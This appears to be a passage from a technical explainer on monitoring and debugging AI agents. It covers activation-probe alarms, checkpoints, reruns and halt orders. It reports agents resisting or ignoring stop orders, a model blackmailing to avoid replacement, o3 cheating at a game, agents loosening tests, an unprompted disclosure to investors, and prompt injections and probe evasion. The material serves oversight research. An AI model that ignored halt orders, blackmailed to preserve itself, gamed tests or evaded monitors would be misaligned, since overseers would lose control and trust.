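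An operator with a particular suspicion can use the transcript to choose which tokens to examine. If an agent reports a test result that does not appear in the tool log, the operator could sensibly start with the tokens of that result, then move to the opening of the turn. If the operator has no particular suspicion, it would make more sense to scan every token with a method that needs less compute, such as a small classifier, and generate descriptions only for the tokens it flags.

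## Activation probes that decide when to pause

The classifier of this kind that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which turns an activation into a single score. It needs so little that a company can run it on every token of every session and have the harness pause the agent whenever the score gets too high, so the operator doesn't have to guess when to look. Only someone who runs the model can set this up.

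### From an activation to an alarm

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.3, and training had produced weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3.6 − 0.6 − 1 = 2, which gives a score of 0.88. An activation of 0.2 and 0.6 would have a total of −1.4 and a score of 0.20.

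To train a probe, researchers run labeled examples through the model and save the activations. They then adjust the weights and the constant to make the average loss as small as possible, leaving the model itself unchanged:

loss = −[y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)]

The label y is 1 for a bad example and 0 for a good one. A score of 0.88 produces a loss of 0.13 if the example is bad and 2.13 if it is good, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

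Training labels usually describe a whole conversation, but an automatic pause needs a score at each token. Two conversations may start with the same harmless paragraphs before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm.

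The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the alarm sounds. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more bad cases, so the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. For Google's probes, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

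### Why most alarms can be false

When bad steps are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a probe's alarms false. Suppose one in every 1,000 steps an agent takes is bad, and a probe has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In 100,000 steps, the probe would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms would be true, or about one in twelve.

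The alarm is still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90. It raises the probability that a step is bad from 0.1 percent to 8.3 percent. A perfect hit rate would increase that only to about 9.1 percent. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

It may be easier to add a second check than to build such a precise probe. If a slower classifier confirmed 90 percent of the true alarms and only 5 percent of the false ones, 81 true and 50 false alarms would reach the operator. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate language model agreed less closely than those of two language models, which is one reason combining a probe with a language model works well.

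### Do activations add to the visible history?

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes as alarms in four settings, two of which involved agents:

| Setting | What the probe tried to predict | When |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation | When the model receives it |
| LASR | Whether a small Llama model will refuse a request | Before it starts its answer |
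| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool result | Before its next action |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | Before each action |

For each setting, Gao compared predictions from the visible text, from the activations and from both. In Models Under Pressure, the text predictor used only the wording of the message. In the other three settings, it also used forecasts from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, about twice the size of the agents' model. The forecasts make the comparison a fairer test of whether an operator would learn anything from the activations that a capable reader could not learn from the same history.

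An operator can learn things from a model's activations that they would miss in the text, because no reader extracts everything from a text and operators often don't have all of the model's input. For example, the input may include a hidden scratchpad or an encrypted summary of earlier work that the operator can't read. In principle, activations add nothing for a reader who has the full input, because the model computes them from that input alone.

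Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5 or 10 percent, then tested them on new cases. The table also includes the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Setting | Evidence used | AUROC | Hits / false alarms, 5% limit | Hits / false alarms, 10% limit |
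|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 38% / 0.3% | 67% / 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50% / 1.0% | 65% / 2.0% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 61% / 4.7% | 74% / 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 72% / 1.8% | 78% / 8.7% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5% / 2.7% | 58% / 20.0% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
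| | Both | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Both | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the two settings without agents. At the 5 percent limit, adding them to the text raised the hit rate by 26 percentage points in Models Under Pressure (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points in LASR (8 to 14). At the 10 percent limit, the gains were 8 points in Models Under Pressure, with an interval that included zero, and 4 points in LASR. About a fifth of the LASR test requests had also appeared in its training data. On the remaining requests, the gains were slightly smaller, at 8 points for the 5 percent limit and 3 points for the 10 percent limit.

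Activations did not help with the agents. In AgentDojo, the text predictor caught 2 of 38 bad cases at the lower limit, and adding activations reduced this to 1. At the higher limit, both versions caught the same 22. In ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations improved the AUROC by 0.02, with an interval that included zero.

The largest gain came where the text predictor was weakest, so a better text predictor might have achieved some of that gain without the activations, but the settings differ in too many other ways to be sure. Even where a probe adds no information, it may be worth using because it takes so little compute. Gao found that saving the activations caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, whereas the text predictor needed a second, larger model.

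### When a good score makes a poor alarm

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one, usually near the top of the range. One AgentDojo probe, which averaged the activations over the agent's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5 percent limit and only 4 at the 10 percent limit. A few very high scores among the safe cases used to set the threshold can push it above the scores of almost all the bad cases.

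When Gao trained a LASR probe specifically for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its hit rate at the 10 percent limit rose from 78 to 81 percent. The same approach at the 5 percent limit made the hit rate much worse.

Setting a threshold also takes dozens of safe examples. Suppose the alarm sounds only for scores above the highest one seen in n independent safe cases. The probability that more than 5 percent of future safe cases will set it off is at most 0.95ⁿ, so n must be at least 59 to bring that probability below 5 percent. If the limit on false alarms is 10 percent of safe cases instead, n must be at least 29. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 safe cases, so Gao set no threshold and the probe raised no alarms.

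The alarm rule failed on AgentDojo even with 100 safe cases. The threshold for activations should have kept false alarms below 10 percent, but it flagged 14 of 75 safe test cases (18.7 percent). Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2 percent of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. An operator could have the same problem whenever an agent gets new tools or a new kind of task. If we treat these figures as ordinary hit and false-alarm rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of trouble by only 2.8.

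False alarms also accumulate over a long task. Gao gave the AgentDojo agent ten attempts at each task and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set one off. If each of n opportunities has an independent false-alarm rate p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An event with a 5 percent chance of happening at each opportunity has a 40 percent chance of happening at least once in ten opportunities and a 64 percent chance in twenty. The invented probe, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent per step, would have an 87 percent chance of causing at least one needless pause in a 200-step task. The chance would be lower if false alarms tended to cluster.

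None of the four settings met Gao's standard for a working alarm, which included a hit rate of at least 80 percent. Gao leaves open the possibility that activation alarms can work. Both agent tests used one layer of a small model, and AgentDojo had 38 bad cases, below the planned minimum of 40.

### Google's probes and the problem of length

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on short prompts and then tested them on attacks hidden in enormous amounts of ordinary code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The results depended heavily on how the probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

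| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average that favors important tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (one version) | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average of any 10 tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

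The simple average failed because a short harmful request hardly affects the average over a million tokens. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solved that problem, but in a long prompt some harmless token is likely to score highly by chance. Averaging over short windows avoided most errors of both kinds. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

Agent sessions can be just as long, and a bad decision may take up only a few sentences, so a probe that averages over a whole session could easily miss it. Kramár and colleagues studied only user prompts and did not test whether a probe could flag an agent partway through its work.

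Probes need so little computation that it is practical to check everything. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error are wide. Deliberately disguised attacks remain a problem, and the probe that Google's researchers selected for further study missed 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

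### What Anthropic's probes detect

Anthropic also uses a probe as the first of two checks for misuse. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system that detects requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe sent 5.5 percent of the traffic to a language model for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms would have led to a refusal. If every alarm had paused an agent and called a person, that person would have spent nearly all their time on conversations the full system would have allowed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a similar pair of checks looks for cyberattacks, and the company gave long agent tasks more weight in training.

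In Claude Code, a different probe screens web pages, files and other tool results for injected instructions before the model receives them. Anthropic does not say whether this probe works from activations. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for, without pausing the agent.

In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the probe, the attacker's success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.18 percent against Opus 5 and from 7.03 to 2.09 percent against the older Opus 4.8. But in one test where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the extra safeguards (0.43 percent) than without them (0.39 percent). These figures measure the safeguards and the model's response together, so they do not show the probe's hit rate.

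Anthropic reports that in a separate test by the company Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, which combines this probe with the command classifier. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded without either safeguard, so the test could show only a small improvement.

The misuse probes look for harmful requests from users, and the injection probe looks for instructions planted by outsiders. Neither is designed to detect an agent's own bad plan. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow an injected instruction or pursue a goal of its own. The injection probe covers only the third. In one incident that informed the list, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server that the user may have wanted to keep. The user's request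 was harmless, and nobody had planted an instruction.

Gao's AgentDojo probe came closer to detecting an agent's plans because it was meant to predict what the agent would do, but the bad behavior in that test still came from a planted instruction. A probe to detect when an agent loosens tests would need many examples of agents doing so, along with similar sessions where changing the tests was legitimate. Real examples of agents overstepping are hard to collect. For each one that Anthropic used to test the command classifier, an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to record and label it.

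### What the operator needs to see

If the interface shows only a score such as 0.97 when an alarm pauses an agent, the operator might wrongly read it as a 97 percent chance that the step is bad. The score reflects the mix of examples used in training, where bad cases are usually far more common than in real use. In the invented example, only 8.3 percent of flagged steps were bad.

The score also comes with nothing the operator can check. They could stop the agent every time the alarm goes off, interrupting eleven good steps for each bad one, or get used to dismissing it, much as testers approved most dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission trial. Either way, the operator adds no judgment, and the harness could apply the same rule without them.

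Evidence from another record can make the decision much clearer. In the earlier auth.ts example, an edit to the test file multiplied the odds of trouble by 20, and the absence of one multiplied them by 0.21. Suppose the invented probe flags a step in such a session, and the log's evidence is independent of the probe's. If the log contains an edit to the tests, the probability of trouble rises from 8.3 to 64 percent, which gives the operator a good reason to investigate. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 2 percent, which is a good reason to let the agent continue.

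A useful alarm would therefore show the behavior the probe was trained to detect and the passage where the score rose. It would also show the pending tool call, whether any part of it had already run, and how often earlier alarms at the same threshold had been right. The operator could often judge a suspected injection in seconds by reading the suspicious line on the web page. A suspected bad plan would take longer, because the operator would have to compare the agent's actions with the original request. A text description of the activations might suggest what to look for, but the operator would need to check that too.

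Some probes cannot show which passage raised their score. The main AgentDojo probe used only the activation at the last token of the agent's input, so it gave one score for everything the agent had received. A probe that scores each token can show where its score rose, although the cause may be earlier in the session.

The interface should also show whether the alarm has a valid threshold for the current kind of task. Gao's browser probe raised no alarms because there were too few safe cases to set a threshold, and on a dashboard this would look the same as a session in which nothing had gone wrong.

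## Stepping through, saving and rerunning an agent

A developer looking for a fault in an agent may want to pause it at every step, not just when an alarm goes off, and try out changes. Programmers do this to ordinary software with a debugger, which halts a program at chosen points, called breakpoints, and lets them inspect or change its data. AgentStepper, Hutter and Pradel's debugger for coding agents, applies the same idea to the agent's loop.

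### What AgentStepper shows

AgentStepper shows a session as two chats side by side, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and its tools. A language model summarizes each message in one sentence, focusing on what has changed since the previous message. The developer can open the full text or compare two prompts. A separate panel lists the changes to the code after each tool call, including those the agent later undid.

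At a breakpoint, the developer can edit the prompt, the model's response, the tool call or the tool's output before the run continues. In the auth.ts task, they could change the first test result from three failures to none and see whether the agent still edits the login code. Adding AgentStepper to three existing agents meant changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

Hutter and Pradel tested the debugger AgentStepper with 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half used it, and the other half read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor.

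| Task | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what an agent had done (median score) | 64% | 67% |
| Finding a bug in the first agent's harness | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Finding a bug in the second agent's harness | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The debugger hardly improved people's understanding of the session, but it seems to have helped them find bugs. In one bug task, the harness failed to apply the agent's changes to the code, but the tool reported success. Someone reading the log would see only the success message, while the panel of code changes showed that the code was the same as before.

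Hutter and Pradel call the improvement on the bug tasks statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. If the debugger made no difference, a gap at least as large as 3 of 5 against 1 of 6 would occur about one time in five. Participants also received finished sessions, so the study tested the display, not the ability to pause an agent or edit its messages.

### What a checkpoint holds

A developer who wants to return to an earlier step, or try the same step twice, needs a checkpoint. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and described five of them in detail:

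| System | What it saves | When it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | By default, when a task is complete | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and commands it recognizes as destructive | Running programs and most of the conversation |
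| Cline | Project files and the matching point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs and files outside the project |
| E2B | The disk and memory of a whole virtual computer | When the developer asks | Anything outside that computer |

Suppose an agent has loaded a large table into a running Python program and spent an hour cleaning it. The cleaned table is a variable in the program's memory, so of these five systems, only E2B would save it directly. The others would restore only the conversation, the files or both, so the agent might refer to a variable that no longer exists.

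None of these systems can unsend an email, reverse a payment or restore a remote database. A second agent that received part of the work may also be outside the checkpoint and keep its later state. The restored agent's history may then not match its surroundings. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent removes malware from a project, scans the files and records that they are clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the newer conversation, the agent may release the infected version as verified. Cline lets users restore files and history separately, which is convenient but allows this mismatch. *Planarian* (2026) therefore treats local files, remote systems and the agent's context as parts that must stay consistent.

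Repeating the agent's actions to rebuild a lost state can cause further damage, because many actions have a new effect each time. *Belayer* (2026) describes a recovery system for agents in training that avoids this by restoring a complete checkpoint and preventing the agents from changing any outside systems. Services that reject duplicate requests offer only partial protection. According to *ACRFence* (2026), restored agents inevitably write different tool calls than they did before, so a service may not recognize the second request as a repeat.

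### Changing one thing and running on

With a checkpoint, a developer can test what would have happened if one thing had been different. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned to an agent, keeps everything before that step identical, and lets the agent continue. If the agent then behaves differently, the missing document may be the reason.

But the agent might have behaved differently anyway. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file at its third step, found the number it needed to change, and fixed the bug. In a rerun from that step, it opened the documentation instead and failed. The paper warns that a single pair of runs cannot establish that reading the test file was decisive, even though it appears to have been.

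After a change, the steps of the original run and the rerun also stop corresponding. In a web-browsing experiment in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), the researchers removed the action an agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28 percent of the time, and the two runs had often reached quite different pages. Comparing the final outcomes of many runs therefore makes more sense than comparing two runs step by step.

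### Why identical inputs give different runs

Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Developers can turn this off on many models by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. Even then, runs can differ. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts first differed at the 103rd token.

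The cause was that servers process prompts from several users together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one ranks higher. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the model then continues from a different text, so everything after that token can change.

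Something similar happens when tokens are drawn at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter considerably for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Reruns are therefore most likely to diverge at close decisions, which are often the ones a developer wants to study.

A checkpoint also usually lacks the server's key-value cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that recomputing the cache can lead to a different output from reusing it, even when no other request is running. With reuse turned off, the same requests produced identical tokens when repeated.

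Special software can make every run identical by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but it slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one early version cut throughput by about 61.5 percent. Identical runs are also no longer guaranteed if the chip or the software version changes. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control any of this, so they have to treat the outcome of a rerun as probabilistic.

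### Comparing a correction with doing nothing

If an agent succeeds after a correction, it might also have succeeded on a second attempt without one. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, borrow the idea of a placebo from medicine to separate the two. They restore the agent to a chosen step, replace its action, and let it continue five times. They then restore it to the same step, repeat its original action, and let it continue another five times:

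causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The agents in this study handled refunds, recalls and damage reports for a simulated online shop, which the researchers could restore exactly. They selected 62 runs in which an agent had failed reliably and asked 13 language models to name one step and an action to replace it.

As a placebo, the researchers repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. This comparison was essential because a developer who tried a useless fix could expect the agent to succeed more than a quarter of the time anyway.

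In one failed run, the agent calculated a customer's compensation and then sent an inadequate email. Seven of the 13 models rewrote the email in a way that made all five continuations succeed. Only one of five succeeded with the original email, so these rewrites each had a causal repair of 80 points. Another model made a plausible correction one step earlier, changing a refund. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo at that step, so the correction scored −60.

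The best model achieved an average repair of 51.3 points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it saw the whole run and knew the agent had failed, but 30.6 when it had to watch the run unfold and choose when to intervene. In the second condition, it often intervened early by making the agent read a document, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions, and the study did not test people.

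### Redrawing a single decision

A developer who has no correction in mind can have the agent make the same decision again and see whether the outcome changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists this as one of five kinds of intervention. The other four are forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's output, editing the earlier history, and switching to another model from that step on.

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so a step can appear to have caused a failure that a later step caused. Suppose the auth.ts agent decides at its fourth step whether to loosen the tests, does so 30 percent of the time, and did so in the run under investigation. If the developer reruns the agent from the first step, only 30 percent of the runs will go wrong, because the agent makes the fourth-step decision again. The developer could mistake this result for a large effect of the first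 step.

Shah's solution is to look for the point of commitment, the last step at which deciding again can still change the outcome. If reruns from any of the first four steps would go wrong 30 percent of the time, and reruns from the fifth would go wrong every time, the fourth step is the point of commitment.

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads a policy and also skips a check, each with a probability of 30 percent, and only the combination causes harm. If both mistakes stay in place, harm is certain. If the agent redoes both steps, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so the two mistakes together account for 91 percentage points of the risk. Redoing either step alone lowers the risk from 100 to 30 percent, which suggests that each mistake accounts for 70 points, but that adds up to 140, far more than 91.

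The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages what each mistake adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

credit for one mistake = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455

Two such shares add up to 0.91. In a simulated case with this structure, Shah's software recovered shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has so far checked the method only against simulations where the cause was known, and the demonstrations use tools without real side effects.

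### Which sentences of the scratchpad matter

Researchers can do the same with a single sentence of a model's reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on 20 solutions that a small open model wrote for difficult math problems.

One method was to cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence, add the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and have the model complete them 100 times. A sentence counts as important if including it changes the answers.

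The other was resampling. They removed a sentence, had the model write on from that point 100 times, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence:

importance = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs that reach answer a without the sentence, q(a) is the share that reach it with the sentence, and Σ means adding up over all the answers. If there are two possible answers, a sentence that raises the share of one from 50 to 90 percent has an importance of 0.51, while a sentence that raises it from 50 to 53 percent has an importance of 0.002.

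Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt mattered most in resampling. A calculation can be necessary for the answer, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will probably redo the calculation if someone deletes it.

One of the problems asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Forcing an answer after that first step would probably produce 20, but letting the model continue would give it a chance to notice the zero. Similarly, an operator who interrupts an agent and demands an answer learns its current answer, which may differ from the one it would have reached by continuing.

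### Sentences that come back

Even resampling can underestimate a sentence's importance, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore removed the idea each time it returned and counted how many removals it took to keep it out. They used the blackmail scenario described earlier, in which a model can use an affair to avoid being replaced. For each of four open models, they took 20 scratchpads that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

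Some of the scratchpads contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such sentences usually stopped reappearing in reruns after one to four removals, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned how to use the affair had more influence on the decision. Only reruns could have revealed this, since many readers would take the sentences about survival for the motive. However, the result concerns only the written sentences, and a drive for self-preservation could still affect a model without depending on any particular one.

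Macar and colleagues also used reruns to study influences that the model never mentions in its scratchpad. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, took scratchpads in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied the opening sentences into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The bias usually built up gradually across sentences, so an operator looking for one false statement to correct might not find any.

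### Why an edited scratchpad may mislead

A developer might also want to know whether an agent would have behaved better if it had stopped to consider the consequences. They can try to test this by adding a sentence to the agent's scratchpad in which it does so, then resuming the run. When Macar and colleagues tried this in the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences taken from other models, or from another run of the same model, had little more.

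The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose one that expressed the desired thought. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten ones, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. The handwritten sentences often did not fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them.

A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a thought doesn't matter. A successful resampled sentence shows what happens when the model arrives at a thought by itself, but it doesn't show that an operator could get the same effect by inserting the thought. Whether a resumed agent accepts a correction is a separate question.

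Editing other parts of the history can cause the same problem. Gerson and Aditya found in January 2026 that OpenAI's o3 model behaved differently in a game after losing a practice round, but telling it that it had lost had little effect.

### Rerunning agents that misbehaved

That game was a version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent. The agent could trade some of its points for a hint, or it could cheat. OpenAI does not let customers restart o3 in the middle of its hidden reasoning, so Gerson and Aditya resampled whole actions instead. For each action in four runs, they continued the run 20 times from just before the action and 20 times from just after it.

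In the two runs where o3 cheated, the most influential action was an early attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt only produced an error message, so it cannot have encouraged cheating by revealing anything useful. In the two runs where o3 bought a hint, the turning point was starting the practice game without trying to read the code.

The researchers call this moderate evidence, which seems right. In one run, the share of continuations in which the agent chose a hint over cheating rose from about 50 to 80 percent over several actions. With 20 reruns at each point, chance alone could produce a difference of 28 points at the usual 95 percent level. Four runs agreed, which makes the finding more convincing, but the same method found no clear turning point for GPT-5.

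In a later project, Aditya and Gerson changed an agent's surroundings instead of its actions. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, to improve a company's email to investors. A legal document in the company's files showed that its main customer used the product for mass surveillance. The agent disclosed this to the investors in 65 percent of runs without being asked. The rate fell to 35 percent when they removed the ethical content from the document, and came close to 3 percent only when they removed several possible reasons for the disclosure at once.

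The agent's stated reasons were a poor guide to its motives, because it endorsed many at once and ethics was not the most frequent. It raised its concerns in 88 percent of emails to the company's board but only 23 percent of those to a regulator, which doesn't fit a purely ethical motive. Aditya and Gerson point out that such experiments can be hard to interpret, since one edit may change several things the agent cares about.

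These experiments can also test explanations from other tools. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts, sampled 30 responses to each version, and measured how often a model's behavior changed. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading names in the code. The researchers tested that explanation by changing the names. They also asked other models to predict the results of such edits, and tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions. The tools' output usually included both the suspected cause and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one led to the other.

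### What twenty clean reruns prove

Suppose a developer restores an agent to the step before a bad action, runs it on 20 times, and never sees the action again. It would be tempting to dismiss the original as a fluke that will hardly ever recur. But if the agent misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the probability of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

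(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The true rate could therefore still be about 14 percent, or one run in seven. The bound falls slowly as the number of reruns rises:

| Reruns without a bad action | Upper bound on the true rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

How much the developer learns from clean reruns depends on how often they suspect the agent misbehaves. If they suspect it misbehaves in 10 percent of such situations, the probability of 20 clean runs is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. An agent that never misbehaves would always produce 20 clean runs, so the likelihood ratio is 0.12, which is substantial reassurance. If the suspected rate is 1 percent, the ratio is 0.82, and the developer learns very little from the 20 reruns.

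The bound also applies only to the situation the developer recreated. If the reruns use simulated tools to avoid sending emails or spending money, the agent may behave differently than it would with the real tools.

### The cost of rerunning and reading

Reruns can answer questions that reading can't, but they take far more computation. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, which a person could read in roughly a quarter of an hour. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take around 30 million tokens, since about half the text is still to be written on average. The researchers used somewhat fewer because they skipped sentences after the model had settled on its answer. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring an agent live.

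Rerunning an agent also means waiting for its tools. The failed runs in the online shop averaged 66 steps. Testing one correction from the middle of such a run, with five continuations and five placebos, would take around 330 more steps. Gerson and Aditya spent about $3,000 in two weeks on their experiments with games.

Reading first and rerunning only what looks suspicious takes the least effort. Aditya and Gerson recommend reading the scratchpad for possible explanations, then changing the agent's surroundings to test them. *Model Incrimination* follows the same two steps in six agent environments.

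At a pause, an operator could do this with even less computation by redrawing only the next tool call, without letting the harness carry it out. If the auth.ts agent asks to edit the test file, the operator could send the model the same context 20 times and compare the tool calls it chooses, with no side effects. If it chooses to edit the tests nearly every time, something in the context is probably leading it there, and the operator should look for the cause before resuming. If it does so only once, the original request was probably an unlucky draw, and refusing it may be enough.

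## Stopping and redirecting an agent mid-task

An operator who thinks something has gone wrong can have the harness stop the agent, or can send the agent a message telling it to stop or change course. The harness stops the agent whatever the model would have written next, but the model might not follow a message. The two methods can be hard to tell apart because an operator may type both into the same chat window.

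### Halt orders during a server check

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested orders to stop during a harmless task. Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received an order to stop immediately, issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control. The order appeared at the end of the command's output in half of these runs and as a separate message in the other half.

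| Where the order appeared | Agents that mentioned it | Agents that stopped | Average further commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.5 |
| As a message | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.5 |

Agents that received the order to halt as a message tended to carry out the rest of the job, write their summary and only then acknowledge the order, sometimes with an apology. An operator who saw that acknowledgment could tell that the order had arrived, but not whether the agent had obeyed it.

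Models differ in how often they stop. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the order in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in every run, but the other five, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

Ignoring an order in a tool's output is partly justified, because attackers also plant instructions there and a well-trained agent should distrust them. But a suspicious agent could have told its operator about the order, and in the first experiment none did. Distrust also can't explain why agents carried on after a separate message.

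The same models were much more likely to decline a task at the start. When the server's login banner prohibited automated access, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in 20 of 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. The wording and task differed from those in the halt experiment, so timing may not be the only cause. Still, giving an agent its limits before it begins seems safer than relying on stopping it later.

### What each kind of stop can teach

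Munirathinam also built an enforced stop, a small program in the harness that scanned every tool result for the halt order's opening marker and ended the loop when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs that contained the order and none of the 60 that did not. Without the program, the same six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total.

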